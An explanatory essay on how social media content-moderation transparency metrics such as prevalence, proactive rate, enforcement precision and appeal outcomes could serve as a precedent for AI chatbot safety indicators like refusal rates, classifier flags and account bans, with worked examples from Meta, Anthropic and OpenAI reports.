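# Social media content moderation transparency metrics as a precedent for AI safety indicators

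## What social media platforms and AI companies measure

Social media companies write rules for what users can post, look for posts that break them, and remove or restrict what they find. Since 2018, the largest platforms have regularly published statistics on this moderation in transparency reports. Companies that run AI chatbots now publish similar figures, including how often a model refuses harmful requests, how much content their software flags, and how many accounts they close.

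Both kinds of figures can serve as safety indicators, which are numbers tracked over time as evidence of whether a deployed system is still as safe as claimed. Tests before release cannot provide this evidence alone, because they measure a system only on the day of the test. Its users and the tricks for getting around its rules change afterward.

### How platform reports began

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) traces transparency reporting to 2010, when Google disclosed that governments in 36 jurisdictions had sent it more than 1,200 requests to remove content or hand over information. Many companies followed after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Facebook published its first report in August of that year, according to its parent company, Meta (2023). These reports counted government requests. Companies later began to publish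 figures on how they enforced their own rules, starting with the online marketplace Etsy in 2015. YouTube and Facebook did so on a far larger scale in the spring of 2018.

In April 2018, YouTube's *More information, faster removals, more people* reported that the company had removed more than 8 million videos between October and December 2017. Software was the first to flag 6.7 million of them, and 76 percent of those were removed before anyone had watched them. Facebook followed in May with figures on six kinds of content. Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, reported that the company had removed 837 million pieces of spam and 2.5 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of the year. Facebook's own technology had flagged nearly all of the spam before any user reported it, but only 38 percent of the hate speech.

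Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote that the company used the same data internally to measure its progress, and that publishing it would push the company to improve faster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, credited the report to years of pressure from advocates and academics (EFF, 2018). It also complained that the report covered posts that broke the rules but left out posts that Facebook had removed by mistake.

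Facebook could not have started its series much earlier. *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Schultz and Rosen, 2018) explains that reviewers used not to record which rule a post had broken, so the company relied on the reason selected by the user who reported it. Facebook changed the review process in 2017 to record the rule, which slowed reviewers down. Usable records began partway through October, and Facebook extrapolated from them to estimate the whole quarter. Publishing a metric of this kind depends on changing how reviewers work months in advance.

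### A post on Facebook

Facebook's software may block an upload before it is posted, for example when an account posts as rapidly as a spammer would. Meta does not include these blocks in its published totals. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, including them would dramatically increase the counts for spam and fake accounts, probably by millions a day.

When a user posts a photograph, a classifier scores it. A classifier is software that scores a post, prompt or answer for a type of harm and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer.

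Facebook records a view when a post appears on someone's screen. Its most important metric, prevalence, is the estimated share of all views that involve violating content, which is content that breaks the provider's own rules or the law, as judged by the provider's reviewers or software. To estimate prevalence, Facebook's staff sampled views and labelled what each one had shown. For nudity and sexual activity, they estimated 7 to 9 views in every 10,000 in early 2018. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figure at 7 to 8 for the second quarter of 2026, though by then the company had begun to use AI tools in the measurement, a change that Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March.

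If a viewer reports the photograph or a classifier flags it, it may join a queue for a reviewer, who decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a case for human judgement, because so much depends on how the people involved know each other. Software is taking over more of this stage. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, also from March 2026, sets out a phased move to enforcement led by AI systems, in which people still control the policies and testing and make the hardest decisions.

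A platform can act on an item by removing it, covering it with a warning, restricting it in some other way or disabling the account that posted it. Content actioned is the number of items the platform acted on in a period, and the proactive rate is the share of those items it found before a user reported them. Neither metric includes rule-breaking posts that nobody found.

The person who posted the photograph receives a notice and can usually appeal. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, the photograph stays hidden while a second reviewer looks at it. If that reviewer agrees with the removal, the removal stands. Otherwise, a third reviewer decides. Meta publishes how many items people appealed and how many it restored, but it does not treat appeals as a measure of accuracy, since people appeal for many reasons. For accuracy, it reports enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions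 that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision*, the company estimates this from a separate sample of actioned items that staff relabel.

### A request to a chatbot

Content moderation for ChatGPT and Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI and Anthropic, begins before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, but to allow questions about violence in history or the news. Anthropic tests each new model with requests that clearly break its rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers and people check the grading, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic publishes the results in a system card, the report on safety tests that an AI developer releases with a model.

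A refusal rate, the share of requests in a stated set that a model declines to fulfil, usually comes from this stage. The developer normally chooses the set, and real users may ask for quite different things.

Classifiers check the prompts and answers in real requests. Anthropic can run several during a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of violation. The flag rate is the share of prompts, answers or conversations that a classifier flags. After a flag, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and may also prevent the user from sharing the chat (OpenAI, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*). In June, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic would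 start informing people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. A count of refusals would miss steered and downgraded answers.

Prevalence for a chatbot should be measured at the point where answers reach users, as the share of messages or users that involve violating content. Anthropic monitors its traffic for the prevalence of particular harms, in part by grouping conversations into broad topics to protect privacy. Some misuse shows up only in aggregate, for instance when an automated influence operation spreads its work over many harmless-looking requests.

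The last stage concerns the account. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, who can appeal. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For the same months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child abuse material, compared with 15,079 from Anthropic.

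Anthropic's headline figure of 11.4 million bans counts accounts banned for any breach of the company's terms, including its rules on which regions it serves. Meta's enforcement report counts pieces of content, and the only accounts it includes are fake ones on Facebook. Anthropic's figure is therefore not directly comparable with a platform's "content actioned" figure.

### The case for copying the platforms

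Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for AI transparency reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how many people asked chatbots for a diagnosis or how often the answer was wrong. They wanted providers to explain how they define and detect each category of harmful output, and to report how often it occurred during the reporting period. They also wanted providers to describe how they enforce any rule against it and what safeguards they use, and to analyze how well each works.

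They wanted this for deliberate misuse, such as fake sexual images of real people, for harm to users who trust a wrong answer about medicine or law, and for output that nobody asked for. Their example of unrequested output is Lensa, an avatar app that produced nudes from women's ordinary selfies. This goes well beyond what platforms report. Facebook's prevalence metric covers breaches of Facebook's rules, and a user who receives bad advice about divorce hasn't broken any. An AI company that copied the platform metrics would report misuse but very little about its own product's mistakes.

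Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reporting was feasible because estimating how often a harm occurs takes only a small sample of conversations. Software could pick out conversations about medicine, for example, and an expert would judge whether the advice was wrong. They did not expect software to do all of the work, arguing that if it could detect every harm, the provider could build the product to avoid those harms and would have nothing left to report. They made an exception for open models, which people can run unobserved on their own machines. For those models, the duty to report would fall on the cloud services that host them.

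Bommasani and colleagues, including both Princeton researchers, turned the idea into a reporting template for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products run on. In 2023, an index by several of the same researchers had scored ten major developers on transparency, and the average was 37 out of 100. The 2024 paper credits platform reports with gathering information in one place, structuring it clearly and, in the better ones, supplying context. It criticizes them because each company chooses its own figures and can report on matters where it looks good. The reports are also hard to compare, and they often omit how the company calculated a statistic.

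The remedy Bommasani and colleagues propose is a fixed list of 100 indicators for every developer. A company that will not disclose an item would still list it, mark the information as unavailable and, if possible, explain why. Many of the items concern training data, labour or energy. The ones closest to content moderation cover the usage policy and its enforcement, the frequency of violations, the accuracy of detection, and whether users learn of decisions and can appeal. Bommasani and colleagues consider the frequency of violations harder to report because many go undetected, and they recommend estimating it by random sampling, as platforms do.

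Outsiders rarely have enough access to a platform to validate what it discloses, so the published information may be inaccurate. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, expects the same problem with AI companies unless the law provides for audits or independent access. A standard list of metrics limits a company's freedom to choose flattering figures, but the company can still report numbers that nobody else can check.

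Voluntary reporting can also stop. Bommasani and colleagues note that new reporting by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021, and X, formerly Twitter, had stopped updating its transparency pages. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, now makes some reporting compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which are designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Anthropic already reports under the act for certain features of Claude.ai.

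### Where a chatbot differs from a platform

Facebook's metrics suit a service on which users write for other users, whereas an AI provider generates the content itself. Vykhrest (2025), who has worked on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI companies should reuse what platforms learned, but notes that social media amplified what users made, while advanced AI systems generate, decide and act. This difference affects how to interpret a worsening metric. When the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, Meta attributed the rise to real-world events. An AI company could give the same explanation for a rise in harmful requests, but hardly for a rise in harmful answers, since its own model produces them.

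Conversations with a chatbot are also private. Much of social media is public, so researchers can see some of what a platform has missed, and anyone who sees a post can report it. OpenAI accepts reports from users, including reports about shared chats. But in an unshared chat, the only person who can complain is often the one who asked for the harmful material, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that little went wrong.

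Schultz and Rosen state that counting views assumes that, within one category of violation, harm grows with the number of times people see the content. This is a reasonable approximation on Facebook, where one post may reach nobody or a million people. But nearly every chatbot answer has only one reader, and the harm depends on what that person does next. One usable set of instructions for a weapon may matter more than a thousand crude jokes, but measuring the share of messages that violate policy counts each message equally.

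Finally, a refusal happens before there is any harm to see. The closest equivalent on a platform is a blocked upload, which Meta excludes from its totals. YouTube also removed millions of videos before anyone had watched them, but a second reviewer could look at one of those videos and decide whether the first had been right. A reviewer checking a refusal has only the request and has to guess what the answer would have contained and what the person wanted it for.

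## Counting enforcement actions and wrongful ones

The number of enforcement actions is the easiest safety indicator to produce, because a company's systems already log every removal or ban. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because very different situations can produce the same total. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 2 percent of them break the rules, and the company catches half of those. It bans 10,000 accounts and misses another 10,000. If its detection improves until it catches every rule-breaker, it bans 20,000 and misses none. If the share of rule-breakers doubles instead and the company still catches half, it also bans 20,000 but misses another 20,000. The number of bans would also double if the user base doubled, if a new rule led to another 10,000 bans, or if the company wrongly banned 10,000 additional users.

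Meta warns readers not to treat content actioned as a measure of how well it finds violations. In its example, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all the posts, and the count rises by 10 million because the spam was crude. The count may then drop sharply after the attack, even if detection has improved.

The total also depends on what the company treats as one item. When Facebook removes a post with four photographs, it counts five items, one for the post and one for each photograph, while Instagram would count one. When Meta disables an account, it counts the posts that disappear with it only if it also acted on them individually. A platform that switched from deleting posts to closing accounts could therefore report less content actioned while taking down more material.

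### Facebook's fake accounts

Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the first quarter of 2019, according to Rosen's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*. The second figure was nearly as large as Facebook's user base of 2.38 billion people a month (Fortune, 2019). Rosen attributed the rise to automated attacks that tried to create large numbers of accounts at once.

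Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, explained why simple bulk attacks dominate the count of disabled fake accounts. Facebook blocks some sign-ups before an account exists, for instance by refusing all traffic from a range of internet addresses. Like blocked uploads, these are left out of the total, because Facebook cannot know how many accounts would have followed. The total does include accounts disabled within minutes of sign-up and those found later. A spammer who tries to create a million accounts from one address therefore adds a million to the total if Facebook catches them just after sign-up, and nothing if Facebook has already blocked the address. Ordinary users don't encounter the accounts in either case. Schultz called the count "very skewed by simplistic attacks" and recommended looking instead at the share of active accounts that were fake, which Facebook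 then estimated at 5 percent.

Others read the same counts as proof of failure. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Munich Security Conference that the company removed more than a million fake accounts a day. Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that Facebook had disabled 1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2019, or about 18 million a day, and took this as a sign of a problem "well out of hand". But if most of those accounts lasted only minutes, the total is weak evidence for his view, as it was for Zuckerberg's.

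The number of enforcement actions still swings from quarter to quarter. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of nearly 60 percent. Over the same two quarters, Meta's estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from about 4 percent to 5 percent.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

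Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, the first period in its series. Anthropic (2026) reported more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
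| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts it serves or break the bans down by reason, so outsiders can only weigh possible explanations for the increase. Growth probably explains much of it. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue therefore grew fourteenfold, while bans grew between sixteen- and seventeenfold. Bans per million dollars of revenue rose from about 590 to 700, a far smaller change than the rise in total bans. However, revenue is a crude substitute for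 the number of users, since free accounts bring in nothing and one large business may bring in millions.

The stated scope of enforcement also widened. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The next edition of the page, Anthropic (2026), added the consumer and commercial terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The company may have started enforcing more rules or may just have described its existing practice more fully. The new wording was already in place for the period with 1.45 million bans, so it cannot by itself explain the rise to 11.4 million in the next period.

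Better detection will probably raise the next count. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it had expanded its systems for spotting violations in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It also warned that some users return through replacement accounts. One person can therefore add several bans to the total.

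In the same documents, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so the share comes to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This estimate is in some ways more informative than the number of bans, because it has a denominator and gives more weight to heavy users than to abandoned sign-ups. Like the number of bans, it leaves out everyone the company failed to detect and would rise if detection improved.

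Finally, the total gives every ban the same weight. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes banned accounts belonging to people who used Claude for cyberattacks, state surveillance or work on weapons. Each of those accounts adds as much to the total as an account opened from an unsupported country.

### Reports of child abuse material

Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children have risen even faster than its bans. The company reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, it counted 15,079 reports instead of pieces of content, and one report can cover several pieces.

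Anthropic's detection methods also changed. For the first two periods, it described only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. From the third period, it also mentioned classifiers, which can detect images that nobody has catalogued.

A breakdown by method, new in 2026, helps to separate these influences. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the reports, a classifier for new material 2,018, and other cases, such as grooming, 193. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not account for the other 254. Since hash matching alone produced more than twice the whole previous total, the classifier is unlikely to explain most of the rise, unless the change of unit badly distorts the comparison. The distortion may be small, because OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives both units for the same six months, and they differ by only 0.3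 percent.

OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, and both are far smaller than Meta's. Meta says it sent over 2.6 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025 alone. These numbers depend on how many people use each service, how many of those people upload pictures, and how thoroughly the company scans those pictures. A company that never scanned uploads would have almost nothing to report, so it would be a mistake to rank the companies' safety by their report counts.

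### Why appeals are a poor measure of mistakes

A low success rate for appeals does not show that a company bans many people wrongly, because most appeals would fail if the bans were sound or if the reviewers were careless. Many readers in China nevertheless took the low rate as evidence of reckless enforcement when Anthropic's figures for early 2026 spread there that October. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, calculated that only 10.5 percent of appeals had succeeded and concluded that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through.

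Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold, so the rate at which bans were overturned roughly tripled. The bans may have become less accurate, or Anthropic may have started to review appeals more carefully or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans. The published figures fit all three explanations.

Only about 3 to 5 appeals arrived for every 100 bans in each period, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. A spammer with a thousand accounts will rarely appeal the bans, while a programmer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to. This makes the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate across all bans. But many people with a good case never appeal, because they do not know how or opening a new account is quicker.

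The appeals process affects appeal statistics. 新智元 collected complaints from users who found no form on the appeal page, or whose emailed support requests were closed automatically. One person had appealed three times and failed each time. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate how a company can receive fewer appeals by making them harder to submit, and how repeated appeals from one person can lower the success rate. Similarly, Meta could not always offer appeals during the pandemic and, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*, left those cases out of its count.

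Rosen cautioned that Facebook's appeals and restorations for a given quarter do not match, because a post restored in one quarter may have been appealed in the quarter before. This delay matters most when the totals are growing fast, as Anthropic's are. Many people banned in June 2026 would have appealed in July. Facebook also restores posts that nobody appealed. If one person successfully appeals the removal of a widely copied post, Facebook can restore every copy.

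Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 leave a wide range for the number of wrongful bans. If the wrongful bans were exactly those overturned on appeal, there were 42,000, or 0.4 percent of all bans. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, there were about 1.2 million. The number could be even higher, since reviewers can reject valid appeals.

### Sampling enforcement decisions

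Enforcement precision avoids most of these problems because the company, rather than the user, chooses which decisions to re-examine. From its relabelled samples, Meta estimates how many items really broke the rules and divides that by the estimated number it acted on. The samples cover many languages. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement, and Meta expresses the uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence range. (Its worked example says that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly" identified, where it must mean correctly.)

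Meta's first published global estimates, for the third quarter of 2025, were that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, its estimates were around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram. About one in eleven Facebook removals was therefore still a mistake, as judged by Meta's own staff.

How large the error rate looks depends heavily on the denominator. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same mistakes, which numbered more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. An AI company could likewise make its error rate look small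 by dividing its wrongful bans by the number of conversations. Meta now publishes the volume of removals, their precision and the number of false positives (items it removed wrongly) together, so readers can choose the comparison themselves.

The number of false positives can also reveal a failure that a quarterly average would hide. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled false positives across Meta's services, though the company described its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent.

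A company can improve its precision by acting only in the clearest cases. During 2025, Meta reduced its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. But according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the changes made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook, and Meta had to take further measures to limit the increase. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules that January. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, objected that the company's figures looked better partly because it was searching for fewer violations. Precision measures only whether a decision followed the rules in force, so it cannot show whether those rules were adequate.

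Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an equivalent estimate on its main transparency page, and OpenAI's page also omits totals for bans and appeals. Anthropic describes its account-level actions and detection systems in an overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), but that report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act, a much narrower scope than that of the 11.4 million bans.

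Meta's method measures decisions about content, so an AI company would need to adapt it to measure account bans. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation, only recently agreed to examine how the company disables accounts. An AI company would have to sample bans and give reviewers the evidence behind each one, such as a conversation, a payment record or a pattern of sign-ups. The sample would not have to be large. If 91 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen bans were correct, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points, whether the company had banned one million accounts or eleven million.

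A single average would still be misleading if most bans were easy cases. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were bulk sign-ups, which the company identified with 99.9 percent precision, and that it banned the other 1.4 million over what people had written, with 80 percent precision. Overall precision would be 97.5 percent, yet 280,000 people would have lost their accounts over conversations that broke no rule. To show this, the company would have to sample each type of ban separately and publish a precision figure for each.

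## Reporting how much was found before a user complained

Besides counting removals, Meta publishes a proactive rate, which it treats as an indicator of how well it detects violations. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the formula, which amounts to:

proactive rate = items the platform found first ÷ (items the platform found first + items it acted on after a user report)

The proactive rate leaves out violating posts that nobody found. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break the rules, and the platform removes 50 of them, 48 because software found them first and 2 because a user complained. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96 percent. The removal rate, the share of all violating posts that the platform removes, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. If the other 950 posts had never existed, the removal rate would be 100 percent and the proactive rate would still be 96 percent.

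The formula also ignores timing. If software finds a post after a million people have seen it, the post still counts as proactively found as long as none of them reported it first. Wrongful removals count too, so a classifier that deletes harmless posts raises the rate, because few people would have reported them. If a user reports a Facebook Page and the reviewer finds a violating post on it, Meta counts that post as proactively found unless someone had reported the post itself.

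Readers can easily mistake the rate for a claim about all the harmful content on the platform. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, its AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. The next day, he told a House committee that the systems could take down 99 percent of such content "in our system" before a human flagged it, which is a much stronger claim. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* compares the two statements and quotes 2020 articles in which Ars Technica, Bloomberg and Fast Company reported that Facebook caught about 95 percent of hate speech.

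### The hate speech figures

In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 23.6 percent of the hate speech it removed before a user reported it, according to Kantor, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*. The rate had reached about 95 percent by November 2020 and more than 97 percent by October 2021. (Meta changed the definition in 2022 and 2023.)

Some of this was real progress. Facebook acted on 2.5 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2018, when the rate was 38 percent, and on 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020. The number it found first therefore rose from about 1 million to 21 million, while the number it acted on after a user report fell from about 1.6 million to 1.1 million. Better software probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Facebook also widened its hate speech rules during those years.

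None of these figures measures how much hate speech Facebook missed, but its staff had estimated that internally. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers used them in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Wall Street Journal reported on them that autumn.

Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints the opening of one of the Journal's articles, describes two of the estimates. In mid-2019, a senior engineer calculated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2 percent of hate speech views. He doubted that Facebook could soon get beyond 10 to 20 percent without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated the share at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for content that broke the rules on violence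 and incitement.

These numbers have different units, and accounts of the documents disagree about them. Kissane quotes a passage that seems to come from the March 2021 analysis, but it gives the share of hate speech posted rather than viewed. Its author called "less than 5%" an optimistic estimate and noted that more rigorous estimates had come closer to 3 percent. The table shows what each figure measures, including the prevalence figure Facebook gave in its defence.

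| Figure | Source | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 97% | Public, October 2021 | Hate speech removed, by number of items |
| 3–5% | Leaked, as the Journal reported it | Views of hate speech |
| Less than 5% | Leaked, as the complaint quoted it | Hate speech posted |
| 0.6% | Leaked | Content that broke the rules on violence and incitement |
| 0.05% | Public, October 2021 | Views of all content |

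Counting views instead of posts can greatly change the result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hateful posts get 100,000 views each and the rest get 10 each. If a platform removes only those 10 posts, it has removed 1 percent of the hateful posts, but they account for 99 percent of the views.

The public has seen only excerpts from the documents, and Kissane cautions that the excerpts lack context and probably omit dissenting views. Still, several documents by different staff contained estimates of 5 percent or less, so the low figure does not depend on one employee's guess.

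### Haugen's criticism and Facebook's reply

Haugen explained the problem with the formula to a UK parliamentary committee in October 2021. She accepted that software was responsible for about 97 percent of what Facebook took down, but said people wanted the answer to a different question: "did you take the hate speech down?" (transcript in UK Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). WIRED also criticized the arithmetic that year.

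The public and internal figures are compatible. If Facebook removed 5 percent of hate speech and found 97 percent of that before a user did, its own detection led to the removal of 4.85 percent of all hate speech and user reports to another 0.15 percent. In *Cross-checking Facebook*, an analysis for the research group Ranking Digital Rights, Rochefort and Rogoff (2021) agreed that the figures did not technically contradict each other, but accused Facebook of a long-standing strategy of obscuring the facts. Even they misstated the published figure, describing it as 95 percent of the posts that Facebook's systems identified as hate speech rather than of the posts Facebook removed.

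Facebook's Guy Rosen denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. In his reply, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but he mainly defended Facebook's moderation as a whole. He wrote that when the company suspects a post is hate speech but isn't confident enough to remove it, it may show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group or person behind it. A count of removals omits these measures. Rosen did not say how many views they prevented, and according to Fox Business, the accounts that had posted the material went unpunished.

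Rosen also argued that Facebook needed a high threshold for automatic removal, because a lower one would delete posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they had faced. The leaked documents support him on this. One discusses training a classifier on 100,000 labelled posts and letting it delete content at 95 percent precision, so about 1 deletion in 20 would be wrong. Its author thought this approach was "never going to make much of a dent". A lower threshold would have removed more hate speech, but also more legitimate posts.

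Finally, Rosen said that prevalence was the better measure. Hate speech made up about 0.05 percent of views, about half the level of three quarters earlier. Prevalence can be this low even if Facebook removes only 5 percent of hate speech, because nearly everything people view is something else. Prevalence is the better guide to what users see, but it doesn't measure detection either, because it would also fall if people posted less hate speech.

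### How the rate can rise without any gain in safety

Suppose that, out of 1,000 violating posts, a platform removes 48 that its software finds and another 12 that users report. The proactive rate is 80 percent and the removal rate is 6 percent. The platform then hides its report button behind several menus, and user reports lead to only 2 removals. The proactive rate rises to 96 percent, although the software finds no more posts than before and 10 more violating posts stay up.

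Facebook did something similar in 2019, according to the documents the Journal reviewed. It cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its software look more successful in the public statistics.

Ignoring reports has the same effect as discouraging them, because a report lowers the proactive rate only if the company acts on it. In March 2020, Facebook warned that some reported content would not get human review, and Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that it was still not fully reviewing reports three years later. In an internal document from 2023, safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these. At most about 4,000 reports a week could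 therefore have counted against the proactive rate. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the Reuters investigation that revealed this, along with Meta's response that the documents Reuters had seen presented a selective view.

Meta began to publish data on scams in March 2026. It removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. If Meta rejected any valid reports about other scam ads that year, acting on those reports would have lowered the percentage.

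A fall in the proactive rate can be easier to interpret. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would search proactively for fewer kinds of violations. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Removals for hateful conduct, Meta's current name for hate speech, fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, and the proactive rate apparently fell from 95 percent to between 66 and 74 percent. By these figures, removals of posts that Meta found before a user reported them fell from about 11.6 million to less than 2 million, while removals after user reports stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 million. Nearly all of the decline in removals was therefore in posts that Meta found itself.

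The lower rate doesn't prove that users saw more hate speech. Meta had also rewritten its rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. In early 2025, removals for hateful content fell to their lowest level since 2018, while Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

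### Private chats have few people to report misuse

On a social media platform, both software and users can detect violations, so the proactive rate at least shows how often software finds them first. Even a private message from a fraudster has a recipient who may complain. But when a fraudster has a chatbot write that message, nobody else is in the chat to report it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

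An AI company's proactive rate for this kind of misuse will therefore be close to 100 percent however poor its detection is. Suppose that 1,000 users ask a chatbot to help them commit fraud, and nobody reports any of them. The proactive rate is 100 percent whether the company's classifiers catch 500 of these users or only 5. If the company published this figure beside Facebook's 97 percent, it would appear to be doing slightly better, but only because it received no reports.

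The rate is somewhat more informative when people other than the user see the output, as with shared chats. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself online can also complain to the company whose model made it. But the company would have to decide whether a complaint from someone without an account counts as a user report. If it doesn't, a ban that follows the complaint could count as proactive.

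Users may also report answers that harmed or misled them. If the company improves its report button and more people flag dangerous medical advice with it, the proactive rate will fall just as the company is learning more about its product's mistakes. Meta acknowledges that its own rate can fall for this reason. A company with a target for the proactive rate would have an incentive not to improve the button.

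### Measuring the share of known violations caught

A better measure of detection is the share of known violations that the company catches. To calculate it, the company needs a set of violations that it found without the classifier it is testing. If the set came from that classifier, the classifier would catch every violation in it by definition.

Outsiders can sometimes build such a set for a public platform. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, collected 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. It watched each post for a month, and 132 (57 percent) disappeared in that time. The group could not tell whether Facebook's software had found them, other users had reported them or the people who posted them had deleted them, so 57 percent is an upper limit on the share the software caught in that month.

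The group then reported the remaining 100 posts from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted 3 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. After appeals, 84 posts were still online. Some of the rejections may have been correct under Facebook's rules, which differ from the group's standard. The result also isn't a removal rate for all hate speech in Myanmar, because the group found its posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, and left out the most dangerous ones because it reported those immediately.

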